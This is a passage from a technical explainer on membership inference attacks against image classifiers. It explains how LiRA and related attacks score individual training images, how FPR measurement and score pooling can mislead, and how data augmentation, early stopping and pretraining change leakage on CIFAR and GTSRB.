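Even 25 false positives is a small count. If an attack's true FPR is 0.1%, a test on 25,000 non-members could easily produce anywhere from 15 to 35 false positives by chance. A result of zero in the same test does not establish an FPR of 0.001%, because an attack with a true FPR as high as 0.012% would still produce no false positives in one test out of 20.

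The problem is much worse with small datasets. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (2026) describes a test on genetic data with 13 members and 103 non-members, where one false positive means an FPR of 0.97%. In one comparison, a simplified version of LiRA had a TPR of 0% with the FPR capped at 1% and 7.69% with it capped at 3%, a difference of one of the 13 members. Jebreel and colleagues note in their review that some published attacks found fairly few members at low FPRs, and that the numbers varied a lot between runs.

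A significance test can at least show whether such a result is better than guessing. *A hierarchical approach for assessing the vulnerability of tree-based classification models* (2025) calculates how likely someone picking records at random would be to find as many members as the attack did by the time they had made the allowed number of mistakes. If members and non-members are equally common, the chance of picking five members before the first mistake is about 1 in 32, or 3%. Five correct answers with no errors would therefore be reasonable evidence of some leakage, but would give little indication of how much.

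Researchers can get more non-member results by repeating the attack on several models. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) say in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* that the number of models multiplied by the number of images should be much larger than 1/FPR, which is 1,000 for an FPR of 0.1%. They used 64 models and 500 images, with each image in the training set of half the models. This gave 16,000 non-member results, so an FPR of 0.1% corresponds to 16 false positives.

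Carlini and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 attack ten times, which gives up to 250,000 results for non-members. At an FPR of 0.001%, at most two of these can be false positives, so LiRA's TPR of 2.2% there is much less certain than its TPR of 8.4% at an FPR of 0.1%. The results also aren't fully independent, because the same images appear in every run.

### What happens when researchers pool scores

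Pooling means putting the scores for many images and models into one list and applying a single threshold to all of them. Jälkö and colleagues say this is often the only practical way to reach very low FPRs, but identify two ways it can mislead.

The pooled FPR is an average of the FPRs for the individual images. A pooled FPR of 0.1% could mean that every image has a 0.1% chance of a false positive, or that 1% of images have a 10% chance and the rest have none. In the second case, a person whose photograph is in that 1% would face a hundred times the published risk of being wrongly identified as a member.

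They fix this by rescaling the scores before pooling them. For each image, they compute the mean and standard deviation of the scores from models that did not train on it, then use these to convert all of that image's scores to a common scale. If the scores follow bell curves, one threshold then gives every image the same FPR.

They tested this on census-type records and on CIFAR-10. Their reference was the average TPR with the FPR set to 1% for each image separately, which required 4,096 models. Ordinary pooling gave TPRs that were too high, while pooling the rescaled scores came close to the reference with only 64 models.

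Whether ordinary pooling is an error depends on what the curve is meant to measure. Leemann and colleagues explicitly let an attacker accept more false positives on some images than on others, as long as the overall rate stays within the limit. This strategy makes sense for an attacker who wants to find as many members as possible in a long list, and an ordinary pooled curve measures its success. The rescaled curve better describes the average risk to one person.

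The second problem comes from the half split. In most experiments, all the models draw their training images from the same fixed pool, so any two training sets overlap heavily. The models are therefore more alike than they would be if each had a fresh training set, and an image's scores vary too little from model to model. This makes members and non-members look easier to tell apart than they are.

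According to sampling theory, if each model trains on a fraction r of the pool, the variance from the choice of training images is multiplied by about 1 − r. With a half split, the variance halves, so the shift d in the bell-curve model appears √2 times its true size. A true shift of 1 would appear as 1.41, which would raise the AUC from 76% to 84% and the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% from 1.8% to 4.7%.

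This is close to a worst case, because some of the variation comes from randomness in training, which pool size doesn't affect. Jälkö and colleagues measured the bias by varying the pool size while keeping the training sets the same size. On medical images of tissue, the average AUC rose further above its true value as the pool shrank, and correcting the variance largely removed the error. On the census-type records, the simple correction overcorrected when the training sets made up a large part of the pool. A version that estimates the two sources of variation separately needs more computation but was generally more accurate.

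The usual CIFAR experiments use this kind of half split, so their figures for LiRA are probably somewhat too high. It is unclear by how much, because Jälkö and colleagues tested image classifiers that had already been trained on other pictures, and adjusted only a small part of each. Training a whole network from scratch involves more randomness, which should make the bias smaller.

### The people a pooled curve leaves out

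Even a perfectly measured TPR at a low FPR is an average over members, so it can hide one person's exposure. Aerni and colleagues show this with an absurd defence that reveals whether one particular person was in the training set, but nothing about anyone else. If there are 25,000 members, identifying that person adds only 0.004 percentage points to the TPR. Adding more well-protected people to the dataset shrinks that contribution further without making the exposed person any safer.

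They also found large differences on CIFAR-10, where LiRA's TPR at an FPR of 0.1% was about 4% over the whole dataset but 99.9% for the most exposed image. They trained 20,000 models to measure the rates for each image separately.

In *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern in seven medical datasets, including chest X-rays and mammograms. The ROC curve for each whole dataset was close to that of random guessing, yet attacks on some patients were almost perfect. They argue that measuring the overall TPR at an FPR as low as 0.01% doesn't solve the problem, and that researchers should report results for each patient.

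To do this with only 200 models per dataset, Knolle and colleagues calculate an AUC for each image. This avoids the main objection to the AUC, that it averages over different people. It also needs far fewer models than measuring directly at a low FPR, because the formula uses only the means and variances of the image's scores. But the AUC for each image still averages over all thresholds. They count an AUC of 95% or more as near-perfect success, but in the bell-curve model, an AUC of 95% means a TPR of 50% at an FPR of 1%, and only 22% at an FPR of 0.1%.

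## How does the likelihood ratio attack judge each image separately?

The LOSS attack applies the same threshold to every image, so it can't distinguish a member from a non-member that is easy to classify. The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) instead compares the model's confidence on each image with the confidence expected if the model had been trained on that image and if it had not.

An example from Oprea (2023), in *Seminar in Computer Security*, shows why the level of confidence matters less than how much training on a record changes it. A simple model that predicts whether people have a disease gives Bob a probability of 55% without his record in the training set and 57% with it. A more flexible model gives him 36% without his record and 70% with it. An attacker who sees 57% from the first model learns almost nothing about whether Bob's record was in the training set. A probability of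 70% from the second model is much better evidence that it was, provided the attacker knows the figure would otherwise be about 36%.

### Four kinds of image

Carlini and colleagues trained 1,024 models on random subsets of CIFAR-10. For each of four images, they drew one histogram of the loss in models that trained on the image and another of the loss in the rest. The images differ in two ways. Models that never saw an image have a low loss on it if it is an inlier and a high loss if it is an outlier. An image is easy to fit if its loss becomes very low in models that trained on it, and hard to fit if some loss remains.

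| | Easy to fit | Hard to fit |
|---|---|---|
| Inlier | The loss is very low with or without training on the image | Some loss remains either way, and training changes it little |
| Outlier | Training takes the loss from high to very low | Training lowers the loss, but it stays fairly high |

The easy outlier gives an attacker the clearest signal. The LOSS attack treats low loss as the best sign of membership, but the easy inlier has low loss and gives almost no signal. The LOSS attack also tends to miss hard outliers in the training set, because their loss is still higher than that of many non-members.

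In *Free Record-Level Privacy Risk Evaluation Through Artifact-Based Methods*, Pollock, Shilov and colleagues (2024) tracked the loss on three CIFAR-10 pictures of frogs during training. The loss on an ordinary frog soon fell close to zero. A frog of an unusual colour kept a fairly high, unsteady loss until about epoch 70, when the network memorised it. The loss on a third frog was higher early on and never became very low.

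They then picked two groups of 100 training images with a high loss early in training. At an FPR of 0.1%, LiRA identified 29% of the images whose loss ended near zero and 12% of those whose loss stayed relatively high. They give the average as 5%, although it is 9.7% in their main results. Both kinds of outlier were more exposed than a typical image by either figure.

### The attack step by step

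To test one image, the attacker does the following:

1. Train many shadow models on random samples of similar data, so that half of them train on the image and half don't.
2. Submit the image to every shadow model and convert each confidence p to a logit, log(p/(1 − p)).
3. Calculate the mean and standard deviation of the "in" scores, from models that trained on the image, and of the "out" scores, from models that didn't. Each pair of numbers defines a bell curve.
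4. Submit the image to the target model and convert its confidence to a logit in the same way.
5. Divide the height of the "in" curve at the target's score by the height of the "out" curve. This is the likelihood ratio.
6. Answer "member" if the ratio is above a chosen threshold.

The attacker doesn't need new shadow models for each image. With the half split described earlier, one collection of models serves for all of them. (A cheaper "offline" version uses only the "out" models.)

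A bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ has this height at a score of s:

height = exp(−(s − μ)² / (2σ²)) / (σ√(2π))

Suppose the target gives an image a confidence of 99.9%, which is a score of 6.91. If the "in" scores have a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 1, the "in" curve has a height of 0.397 there. If the "out" scores have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.5, the "out" curve has a height of 0.0089. The ratio of the two heights shows that this score is about 44 times as likely for a member as for a non-member.

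Suppose an easier image has the same confidence and the same "in" curve, but its "out" scores have a mean of 6.5 and a standard deviation of 1. The "out" curve has a height of 0.367 at that score, so the ratio is only 1.08. In the membership game with a fair coin, the first image would have a 98% chance of being a member, and the second would have a 52% chance.

The table adds a third image, a hard outlier on which the target's confidence is only 60%. The last two columns show the chance that LiRA would classify the image as a member at a threshold of 40, first for a target that trained on the image and then for one that didn't.

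| Image | Confidence | "In" mean and sd | "Out" mean and sd | Ratio | "Member" if trained on | "Member" if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy outlier | 99.9% | 7, 1 | 3, 1.5 | 44 | 56% | 0.5% |
| Easy inlier | 99.9% | 7, 1 | 6.5, 1 | 1.08 | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| Hard outlier | 60% | 1, 1 | −3, 1 | 276 | 86% | 0.2% |

The LOSS attack would rank the first two images equally and the third far below them. LiRA ranks the third image highest because its confidence of 60% is far above the 5% or so it would normally get. With this threshold, LiRA would classify the easy inlier as a non-member, but a ratio so close to 1 means the score provides almost no evidence either way.

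When the confidence is extremely high, a computer may round it to exactly 1, and the logit formula then divides by zero. Carlini and colleagues avoid this by adding up the probabilities of all the wrong classes instead of subtracting the confidence from 1. This requires the full list of probabilities. An attacker who can see the network's raw scores can compute the logit as the correct class's score minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the other classes' scores. For the earlier picture of a cat, with scores of 4, 1 and 0, this gives 4 − log(e¹ + e⁰), or about 2.69.

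### Why use a ratio, and why only one number?

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result in statistics, no test has a higher TPR at a given FPR than one that applies a threshold to the likelihood ratio. Suppose a score can be high, medium or low. Members get a high score 30% of the time and a medium score 20% of the time, while non-members get them 1% and 9% of the time. An attacker who can accept an FPR of 1% should answer "member" for every high score and no others, which finds 30% of members. If the attacker used medium scores instead, they could answer "member" for only one in nine of them, and would find about 2% of members.

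Ideally, the attacker would apply the lemma to the whole model, comparing how likely training was to produce exactly this network with and without the image in the training set. Nobody can calculate those probabilities for a network with hundreds of thousands or millions of weights, and a black-box attacker can't even see the weights. LiRA therefore uses a single number, the model's score on the image. An attacker can use shadow models to estimate how that score is distributed when the image is in the training set and when it isn't.

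This weakens the guarantee, because LiRA is now the best possible test only among those that use this score, and only if the two bell curves are accurate. But the loss of information may be small. Sablayrolles and colleagues showed in 2019 that, under simplifying assumptions about training, the best possible attack depends on the model only through its loss on the example. When Carlini and colleagues also gave the attacker information about the model's gradients, the AUC rose, but they saw no improvement at low FPRs.

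The final step still applies one threshold to all images, but to the ratio instead of the loss. *Bayesian Low-Rank Posteriors for Scalable Membership Inference* (2026) points out that this controls the FPR only across all the images together, not for each one. In the table above, the FPR is 0.5% for the first image and almost zero for the second, an easy inlier where allowing more false positives would identify almost no more members.

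### Do the scores follow bell curves?

LiRA fits bell curves because it has to estimate rare events from few examples. An attacker with 128 "out" scores for an image can't directly measure how often a one-in-a-thousand score occurs, but can estimate it from the bell curve's mean and standard deviation. LiRA uses the logit because, for easy images, confidence piles up near 1 and loss near 0, so their distributions look nothing like bell curves.

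Carlini and colleagues used histograms to show that logits are roughly bell-shaped, and Oprea lists the lack of a statistical test as a limitation of their work. Brännvall (2026) ran such a test in *Exponential-Family Membership Inference*, using about 128 "in" and 128 "out" scores for each image. If every distribution were a perfect bell curve, the test would wrongly reject about 5% of them. It rejected about 6% for a Wide ResNet, a wider version of ResNet, on CIFAR-10. For a ResNet on CIFAR-100, it rejected 74% of the "in" distributions and 11% of the "out" ones.

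LiRA still did well on that ResNet. Brännvall attributes this to the target's score usually falling near the middle of the distribution, where a bell curve fits well. That explanation seems incomplete, because a member's score may be in the middle of the "in" curve but far out on the "out" curve, whose far end determines how often false positives occur. The "out" distributions in this case were much closer to the assumed shape, which probably helped.

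The attack can find far fewer members if it fits a different kind of curve. With 64 shadow models on CIFAR-10, LiRA found 12.9% of members at an FPR of 1% using bell curves. Brännvall also tried three other families of curves, fitted to the loss or the confidence, and the attack found only about 2% of members with each. The AUCs for these three were between 65% and 70%, not far below LiRA's 72%.

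### Earlier attacks that adjusted for difficulty

Before LiRA, an attack by Song and Mittal already allowed for some images being harder than others by adjusting for the class. It compares the target's output with typical outputs for members and non-members in that class. This makes sense if some classes, such as breeds of dog, are harder to tell apart than others. But many images are unusually easy or hard for their class. Carlini and colleagues found that separate loss thresholds for each class slightly improved the AUC on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but not the balanced accuracy or the TPR at low FPRs.

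Other attacks adjust for each image. Watson and colleagues take the target model's loss and subtract the average loss of shadow models that didn't train on the image. Sablayrolles and colleagues use a threshold near the midpoint between the average loss of models trained on the image and the average loss of models that weren't. Long and colleagues select the images whose features in the network least resemble those of any other image, and estimate how often a non-member's loss would be as extreme as the one observed. Ye and colleagues set each image's threshold by counting "out" models, so for an FPR of 1% they choose the loss that only 1% of those models go below.

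Carlini and colleagues compared these attacks using 256 shadow models. The TPRs are at an FPR of 0.1%.

| Attack | CIFAR-10: balanced accuracy | CIFAR-10: TPR | CIFAR-100: balanced accuracy | CIFAR-100: TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and Mittal | 59.5% | 0.1% | 77.3% | 1.4% |
| Watson and colleagues | 59.1% | 1.3% | 70.1% | 5.4% |
| Sablayrolles and colleagues | 56.3% | 1.7% | 69.1% | 7.4% |
| Long and colleagues | 53.5% | 2.2% | 54.5% | 4.7% |
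| Ye and colleagues | 60.3% | – | 76.9% | – |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% | 82.6% | 27.6% |

On CIFAR-100, the class-based attack by Song and Mittal is 8 points more accurate than the one by Sablayrolles and colleagues, but finds only a fifth as many members at the low FPR. The order on CIFAR-10 is similar. Adjusting for each image looked worse when attacks were judged by accuracy, which may be why later researchers made little use of the 2019 method by Sablayrolles and colleagues.

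The attack by Ye and colleagues has no TPR in the table because it relies on counting, which can't reach an FPR below one divided by the number of shadow models. An FPR of 0.1% would need at least 1,000 shadow models. Long and colleagues extrapolate beyond the losses they observed, but with flexible curves that can be very inaccurate outside the data. The other two per-image attacks use only averages. They ignore the spread of an image's scores and the distance between its two averages.

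### What each part of LiRA adds

Carlini and colleagues also built up LiRA one part at a time, starting from the LOSS attack, and again reported TPRs at an FPR of 0.1%.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| LOSS attack | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| + a threshold for each image | 1.7% | 7.4% |
| + logits instead of losses | 1.9% | 2.8% |
| + likelihood ratio from bell curves | 5.6% | 24.1% |
| + several queries per image (full LiRA) | 8.4% | 27.6% |

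Without a separate threshold for each image, the other improvements are almost useless. An attack that used logits and several queries but one shared threshold had a TPR of 0.1% on both datasets, the same as guessing.

Switching to logits made the attack worse on CIFAR-100 until the likelihood ratio was in place. The formula for the ratio suggests why. When both curves have the same standard deviation σ, it simplifies to:

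log(ratio) = (in mean − out mean) / σ² × (score − midpoint of the two means)

The attack by Sablayrolles and colleagues uses only the last part, the distance from the midpoint. An easy inlier's confidence might vary between 99% and 99.99% from model to model, whether or not the models trained on it. Its loss would vary by only 0.01, but its logit would vary by 4.6. On the logit scale, a chance fluctuation can therefore put a non-member near the top of the attacker's list. The likelihood ratio prevents this by multiplying the distance by the gap between the two means, which is close to zero for such an image.

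The gap seems to matter more than each image's own spread. With 1,024 shadow models on CIFAR-10, using the same two standard deviations for all images lowered the TPR only from 8.4% to 7.9%.

The last step uses data augmentation. The CIFAR-10 network trained on randomly mirrored and shifted copies of its images, with 162 possible versions of each, and training lowers the loss on those copies too. The attacker can submit several versions of an image and multiply their likelihood ratios, as if the scores were independent. Adding just the mirror image raised the TPR from 5.6% to 7.5%. Using 18 versions raised it to 8.4%, and using all 162 gave no further improvement.

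The gain from each part depends on the order in which the researchers added them, so the table doesn't show how much each part contributes on its own. In the offline version on CIFAR-10, switching to logits raised the TPR from 1.3% to 4.7%, and adding the bell curves after that didn't raise it further.

Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues later reproduced the overall result in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*. On their standard CIFAR-10 classifiers, LiRA had a TPR of 10.3% at an FPR of 0.1%, compared with a TPR of 0.1% for an attack using a single shared threshold. LiRA was much weaker on classifiers trained with stronger measures against overfitting.

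### LiRA against newer attacks

Carlini and colleagues published the final version of their paper in 2022, so their comparison leaves out several later attacks. The main competing attack is the robust membership inference attack (RMIA), from *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* by Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023). For each image, RMIA divides the target model's confidence by the average confidence of the shadow models. It then computes the same ratio for many random images. In the simplest form of RMIA, the image's score is the percentage of random images with a lower ratio. For example, if the target model gives an image 99% confidence and the shadow models average 66%, the ratio is 1.5. If 95% of the random images have a lower ratio, the image scores 95%.

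Zarifzadeh and colleagues object that LiRA never makes this comparison with other images, so an attacker using it can't tell whether an apparently large change is unusual. They say that RMIA beats LiRA along the whole ROC curve with any number of shadow models, and that its advantage is largest when there are few.

Later tests by other researchers support RMIA's advantage over LiRA with few shadow models but not with many. Pollock and colleagues gave each attack 256 shadow models on CIFAR-10. At an FPR of 0.1%, LiRA found 9.7% of members and RMIA found 5.0%. They also report that the attack by Ye and colleagues found 4.2% at the same FPR with 128 "out" models. This is surprising because counting alone shouldn't reach an FPR below about 0.8% with that many models.

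Brännvall shows that LiRA and RMIA are the two ends of one family of attacks. In its simplest form, RMIA ranks images by how far the target's loss is below a kind of average over all the shadow models, without separating "in" models from "out" models. LiRA estimates four numbers for each image. Two other attacks fall between them. The table gives TPRs at an FPR of 1% with 254 shadow models, averaged over 32 targets.

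| What the attack estimates for each image | CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | CIFAR-100, ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One average (RMIA) | 11.3% | 33.0% | 43.4% |
| "In" and "out" means | 13.2% | 35.4% | 64.5% |
| Both means and one standard deviation | 14.2% | 38.3% | 66.0% |
| Both means and both standard deviations (LiRA) | 14.3% | 38.5% | 68.2% |

Separating the two means accounts for much of LiRA's lead, especially on the CIFAR-100 ResNet. This fits the earlier evidence that the gap between the means matters most. LiRA beat RMIA on all 12 combinations of dataset and network that Brännvall tested, though sometimes only slightly. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet, for example, LiRA's TPR was 5.0% and RMIA's was 4.8%. These tests used only the simplest setting of RMIA, so a tuned version might do better.

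*Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) introduced another attack, BASE. It reports that BASE matches or exceeds the best existing attacks, but also proves that BASE ranks images exactly as RMIA does in its simplest setting. Brännvall's own attack, BaVarIA, improves how LiRA estimates the standard deviations. With 64 shadow models, it raised the TPR at an FPR of 1% by less than one percentage point on every dataset, and with many more shadow models it gives the same results as LiRA.

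LiRA remains the standard for attackers who can train a few hundred shadow models. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues conclude that newer attacks do not outperform it when more than 128 shadow models are available. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) describes LiRA as the main benchmark for new attacks, and *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) says it is widely seen as the closest practical approximation to a record's true vulnerability.

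LiRA doesn't find every exposed image. Pollock and colleagues collected all the training images that LiRA, RMIA or the attack by Ye and colleagues identified at an FPR of 0.1%. LiRA found about 93% of them. The remaining 7%, roughly 180 images, would have looked safe to a developer who tested the model with LiRA alone.

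## What happens to the ROC curve as a classifier is overfitted more or less?

Researchers test how overfitting affects an attack by training the target model in different ways, keeping the images and the attack the same, and plotting an ROC curve for each version of the model. Two studies from 2026 did this with LiRA, the attack that compares each image's score with the scores expected for that image. In both, the left end of the curve fell steeply as overfitting decreased, but its height did not closely follow the accuracy gap. The studies disagree about how much a well-trained classifier still leaks.

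### How to compare several curves

All the curves meet in the top right corner, so the differences are easiest to see on the left, by comparing the heights of the curves at a low FPR such as 0.1%. On logarithmic axes, equal vertical distances mean equal ratios, so the curve for a classifier with a TPR of 20% is as far above one with a TPR of 2% as that curve is above one with a TPR of 0.2%. Guessing, with a TPR of 0.1%, is only about 30% of that distance below the lowest of the three.

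The same distance on a logarithmic axis can represent very different numbers of members. With 30,000 members, a drop in the true positive rate from 20% to 2% means the attacker identifies 5,400 fewer of them, while a drop from 2% to 0.2% means 540 fewer.

The slope of the curve also matters. With random guessing, cutting the FPR tenfold also cuts the TPR tenfold. If a classifier's curve is nearly flat, the attacker can require much stronger evidence and still identify almost as many members. If two classifiers' curves cross, which one leaks more depends on the FPR, so comparing their TPRs at a single FPR isn't enough.

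Each curve also has its own thresholds. An FPR of 0.1% might require a likelihood ratio threshold of 40 on one classifier and 10 on another. Comparing the attacker's results at the same FPR may therefore mean using a different threshold for each classifier.

### Ten ways of altering the training images

Rahmani and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on half of the 60,000 CIFAR images and attacked them with LiRA. They kept the network design and the training images the same and changed only the augmentation. They don't say which CIFAR set they used, but the accuracies point to CIFAR-10. They tried four techniques, alone and in combination:

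- Cropping uses a randomly placed window of the image, which in effect shifts the picture by a few pixels.
- Mirroring flips the image from left to right at random.
- Cutout blanks out a randomly placed patch.
- CIFAR-Policy is a set of alterations from AutoAugment, a method that searches automatically for the augmentations that work best on a dataset.

The table lists the results from most to least leakage. The gaps are differences between the published accuracies.

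| Augmentation | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Accuracy gap (points) | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 76.55% | 23.5 | 19.56% |
| Cutout | 99.2% | 76.49% | 22.7 | 9.95% |
| Cutout + mirroring | 98.9% | 81.43% | 17.5 | 4.61% |
| Mirroring | 98.75% | 72.59% | 26.2 | 4.52% |
| CIFAR-Policy | 99.4% | 80.75% | 18.7 | 2.91% |
| Cropping | 95.75% | 84.26% | 11.5 | 0.73% |
| Cropping + Cutout | 96.81% | 85.29% | 11.5 | 0.63% |
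| Cropping + Cutout + mirroring | 95.35% | 84.16% | 11.2 | 0.54% |
| Cropping + mirroring | 92.93% | 82.43% | 10.5 | 0.33% |
| All techniques | 94.94% | 89.15% | 5.8 | 0.18% |

With all the techniques together, the accuracy gap fell to a quarter of its original size, and the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% fell by a factor of 109. At that FPR, on the graph described above, the curve would be 46 millimetres above guessing with no augmentation and 5 millimetres above it with all the techniques. If the attacker tests all 60,000 images and accepts 30 false positives, LiRA finds about 5,870 members when the network was trained without augmentation and 54 when it was trained with all the techniques, compared with 30 for guessing.

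Cropping alone cut the TPR by a factor of 27, compared with 4 for mirroring and 2 for Cutout. One likely reason is the number of versions of each image that the network trains on. Mirroring produces only two, while the small shifts in Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 training produced 81. A network that rarely trains on exactly the same picture twice has less opportunity to fit that picture's details.

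Leakage and the gap between training and test accuracy can move in opposite directions. Mirroring widened the gap from 23.5 to 26.2 points, because test accuracy fell by 4 points, but it reduced the attack's TPR from 19.56% to 4.52%. Adding Cutout then narrowed the gap by almost 9 points without reducing the TPR.

The fall in test accuracy is odd, since mirroring an image doesn't change its class and normally helps. It may be due to an unlucky training run. Rahmani and colleagues give one figure for each technique and don't report how much it varies, so the order of the four rows with cropping but without CIFAR-Policy means little. The difference between those rows and the top of the table is much too large to be chance.

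A more serious uncertainty is how closely the shadow models matched the targets. Rahmani and colleagues don't report how many shadow models they trained for these tests, or whether they used the same augmentation for them as for the target. A mismatch in augmentation can change the TPR by a factor of several, so some of the drop could come from poorly matched shadow models.

### One network at six points in training

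In a second experiment, Rahmani and colleagues saved a network at six points during training and attacked each version. They seem to have trained this network without augmentation, since its final accuracies almost match those of the unaugmented network above.

| Checkpoint | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Accuracy gap (points) | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (earliest) | 75.9% | 67.4% | 8.5 | 0.1% |
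| 2 | 86% | 68.3% | 17.7 | 0.16% |
| 3 | 93.6% | 72.3% | 21.3 | 4.6% |
| 4 | 97.4% | 73.2% | 24.2 | 8.31% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 75.7% | 24.1 | 14.63% |
| 6 (final) | 100% | 76.8% | 23.2 | 18.28% |

At the first checkpoint, LiRA did no better than guessing at this FPR, although the network was already overfitted by 8.5 points. The correctness attack, which calls every correctly classified image a member, would still have an advantage of 8.5 points at that checkpoint, but with a TPR of 75.9% and an FPR of 67.4%. An attacker couldn't identify anyone with confidence at such a high FPR. On the graph with logarithmic axes, that point is at the far right and only 1 millimetre above the line for guessing.

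The gap doubled between the first two checkpoints while the TPR hardly changed. The TPR then rose almost 30-fold by the third checkpoint, although the gap grew by less than 4 points. Over the last three checkpoints the gap shrank slightly, from 24.2 to 23.2 points, but the TPR more than doubled.

The accuracy gap doesn't measure the network's growing confidence about training images it already classifies correctly. Rahmani and colleagues don't give the loss at each checkpoint, but Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning*, give it for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. From epoch 110 to 200, the accuracy gap stayed between 37 and 39 points and the average test loss barely changed. The average training loss fell from 0.054 to 0.005, which corresponds to confidence rising from about 94.8% to 99.5%. They report that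 attacks improved steadily as training progressed.

Rahmani and colleagues conclude that early stopping, ending training before the network fits its training images too closely, can reduce leakage. In their own experiment, though, test accuracy was still rising at the end, so a developer who stopped when it peaked would have kept the final version, which leaked the most. Stopping at the second checkpoint would have lowered test accuracy by 8.5 points. The network with all the augmentations had about the same TPR as that checkpoint (0.18% against 0.16%) but classified 89% of the test images correctly instead of 68%.

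The early checkpoints may also look safer than they were. If Rahmani and colleagues trained the shadow models to the end, the expected scores LiRA computes from those models would not match the scores of a half-trained target.

### Standard, stronger and pretrained versions

Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues compared three kinds of classifier, two of which appeared in the earlier comparison of overfitting measures.

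The standard version is a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a Wide ResNet for CIFAR-100. Its training follows Carlini and colleagues, with random cropping, mirroring and Cutout.

The stronger version uses the same networks but does more to prevent overfitting. It replaces Cutout with CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training image into another and mixes their labels in proportion to the area each image fills. It also rotates the images slightly and varies their colours. Dropout switches off a random 10% of the network's units at each update. Weight decay, which pulls all the weights slightly towards zero, is twice as strong.

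The pretrained version uses transfer learning. It starts from EfficientNet-V2, a network already trained on ImageNet, which is a much larger collection of photographs. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues then fine-tuned it on the CIFAR images for five epochs, with similar augmentation but more dropout and weight decay.

For each version, they trained 256 models and used each one as the target, with the other 255 as shadow models. The attacker therefore knew exactly how the developer had trained the target. LiRA used 18 shifted and mirrored versions of each image. The table gives averages over the 256 targets and includes GTSRB, a collection of images of German traffic signs in 43 classes.

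| Classifiers | Test accuracy | Accuracy gap (points) | AUC | TPR at 0.1% FPR | TPR at 0.001% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 93.6% | 6.3 | 76.5% | 10.27% | 3.96% |
| CIFAR-10, stronger | 94.1% | 4.7 | 65.8% | 2.72% | 0.25% |
| CIFAR-10, pretrained | 97.0% | 1.7 | 56.6% | 0.52% | 0.07% |
| CIFAR-100, standard | 69.3% | 27.5 | 88.3% | 15.79% | 4.62% |
| CIFAR-100, stronger | 68.2% | 11.5 | 75.3% | 3.10% | 0.35% |
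| CIFAR-100, pretrained | 83.6% | 9.2 | 67.8% | 2.37% | 0.27% |
| GTSRB, standard | 98.7% | 0.6 | 53.1% | 0.27% | 0.04% |
| GTSRB, pretrained | 98.9% | 0.4 | 51.7% | 0.11% | 0.006% |

Protection did not reduce accuracy on CIFAR-10, where the stronger version was slightly more accurate than the standard one and the pretrained version was 3.4 points more accurate. On CIFAR-100, the stronger version lost 1 point and the pretrained version gained 14. The traffic-sign classifiers barely overfitted to begin with, and LiRA did only slightly better than guessing on them.

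An FPR of 0.001% allows no false positives among about 25,000 non-members, so the TPR in that column is the share of members that scored higher than every non-member. On CIFAR-10, about 990 images did so for the standard version, 62 for the stronger version and 16 for the pretrained one. Random scores would put about one member above all the non-members. The TPR also varied a lot between targets. For the pretrained version, the standard deviation was 0.061 percentage points, almost as large as the average of 0.065%.

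Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues set these thresholds using the target's own scores and true membership, which an outside attacker wouldn't have. They describe the results as upper bounds on the risk.

### Why the left end moves more than the AUC

The attack's AUC fell from 76.5% on the standard CIFAR-10 classifier to 56.6% on the pretrained one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%, so the attack's margin over guessing shrank to a quarter. The TPR fell by a factor of 20 at an FPR of 0.1% and by a factor of about 60 at 0.001%. On CIFAR-100, the AUC's margin over guessing roughly halved, while the TPR at the same FPRs fell by factors of 7 and 17.

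Any weaker signal would be expected to produce some of this difference. In the simple bell-curve model described earlier, all members' scores are shifted up by the same amount, and that amount determines the whole ROC curve. The next table gives the TPRs the model predicts when the shift is calculated from each AUC.

| CIFAR-10 classifiers | TPR at 0.1% FPR: predicted | TPR at 0.1% FPR: measured | TPR at 0.001% FPR: predicted | TPR at 0.001% FPR: measured |
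|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.9% | 10.27% | 0.059% | 3.96% |
| Stronger | 0.59% | 2.72% | 0.011% | 0.25% |
| Pretrained | 0.21% | 0.52% | 0.003% | 0.07% |

These changes in AUC would have cut the TPR by a factor of 9 at the higher FPR and 21 at the lower one even if every image had been equally exposed. The measured TPR fell by factors of 20 and 61, so reducing overfitting weakened the attack on the most exposed images more than the average suggests.

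The measured TPRs are also above the predicted ones in every row, so a few images remain much more exposed than the rest, even in the pretrained classifiers. The slopes of the ROC curves are consistent with this. When the attacker cuts the FPR from 0.1% to 0.001%, the TPR from guessing falls by a factor of 100. All three CIFAR-10 curves are flatter than that, and the standard version's is the flattest. Its TPR falls by a factor of 2.6, compared with 11 for the stronger version and 8 for the pretrained one.

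### Raising the dose

Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues also tested 22 configurations of a small Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, using the version of LiRA that applies the same standard deviations to all images. The table shows some of these configurations. Those in the middle rows are all variations on the one with cropping, mirroring and Cutout.

| Configuration | Test accuracy | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
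| Cropping + mirroring | 93.0% | 8.47% |
| Cropping + mirroring + Cutout | 93.8% | 5.93% |
| … with 10% dropout | 92.8% | 3.21% |
| … with 25% dropout | 92.2% | 2.24% |
| … with 50% dropout | 90.0% | 1.01% |
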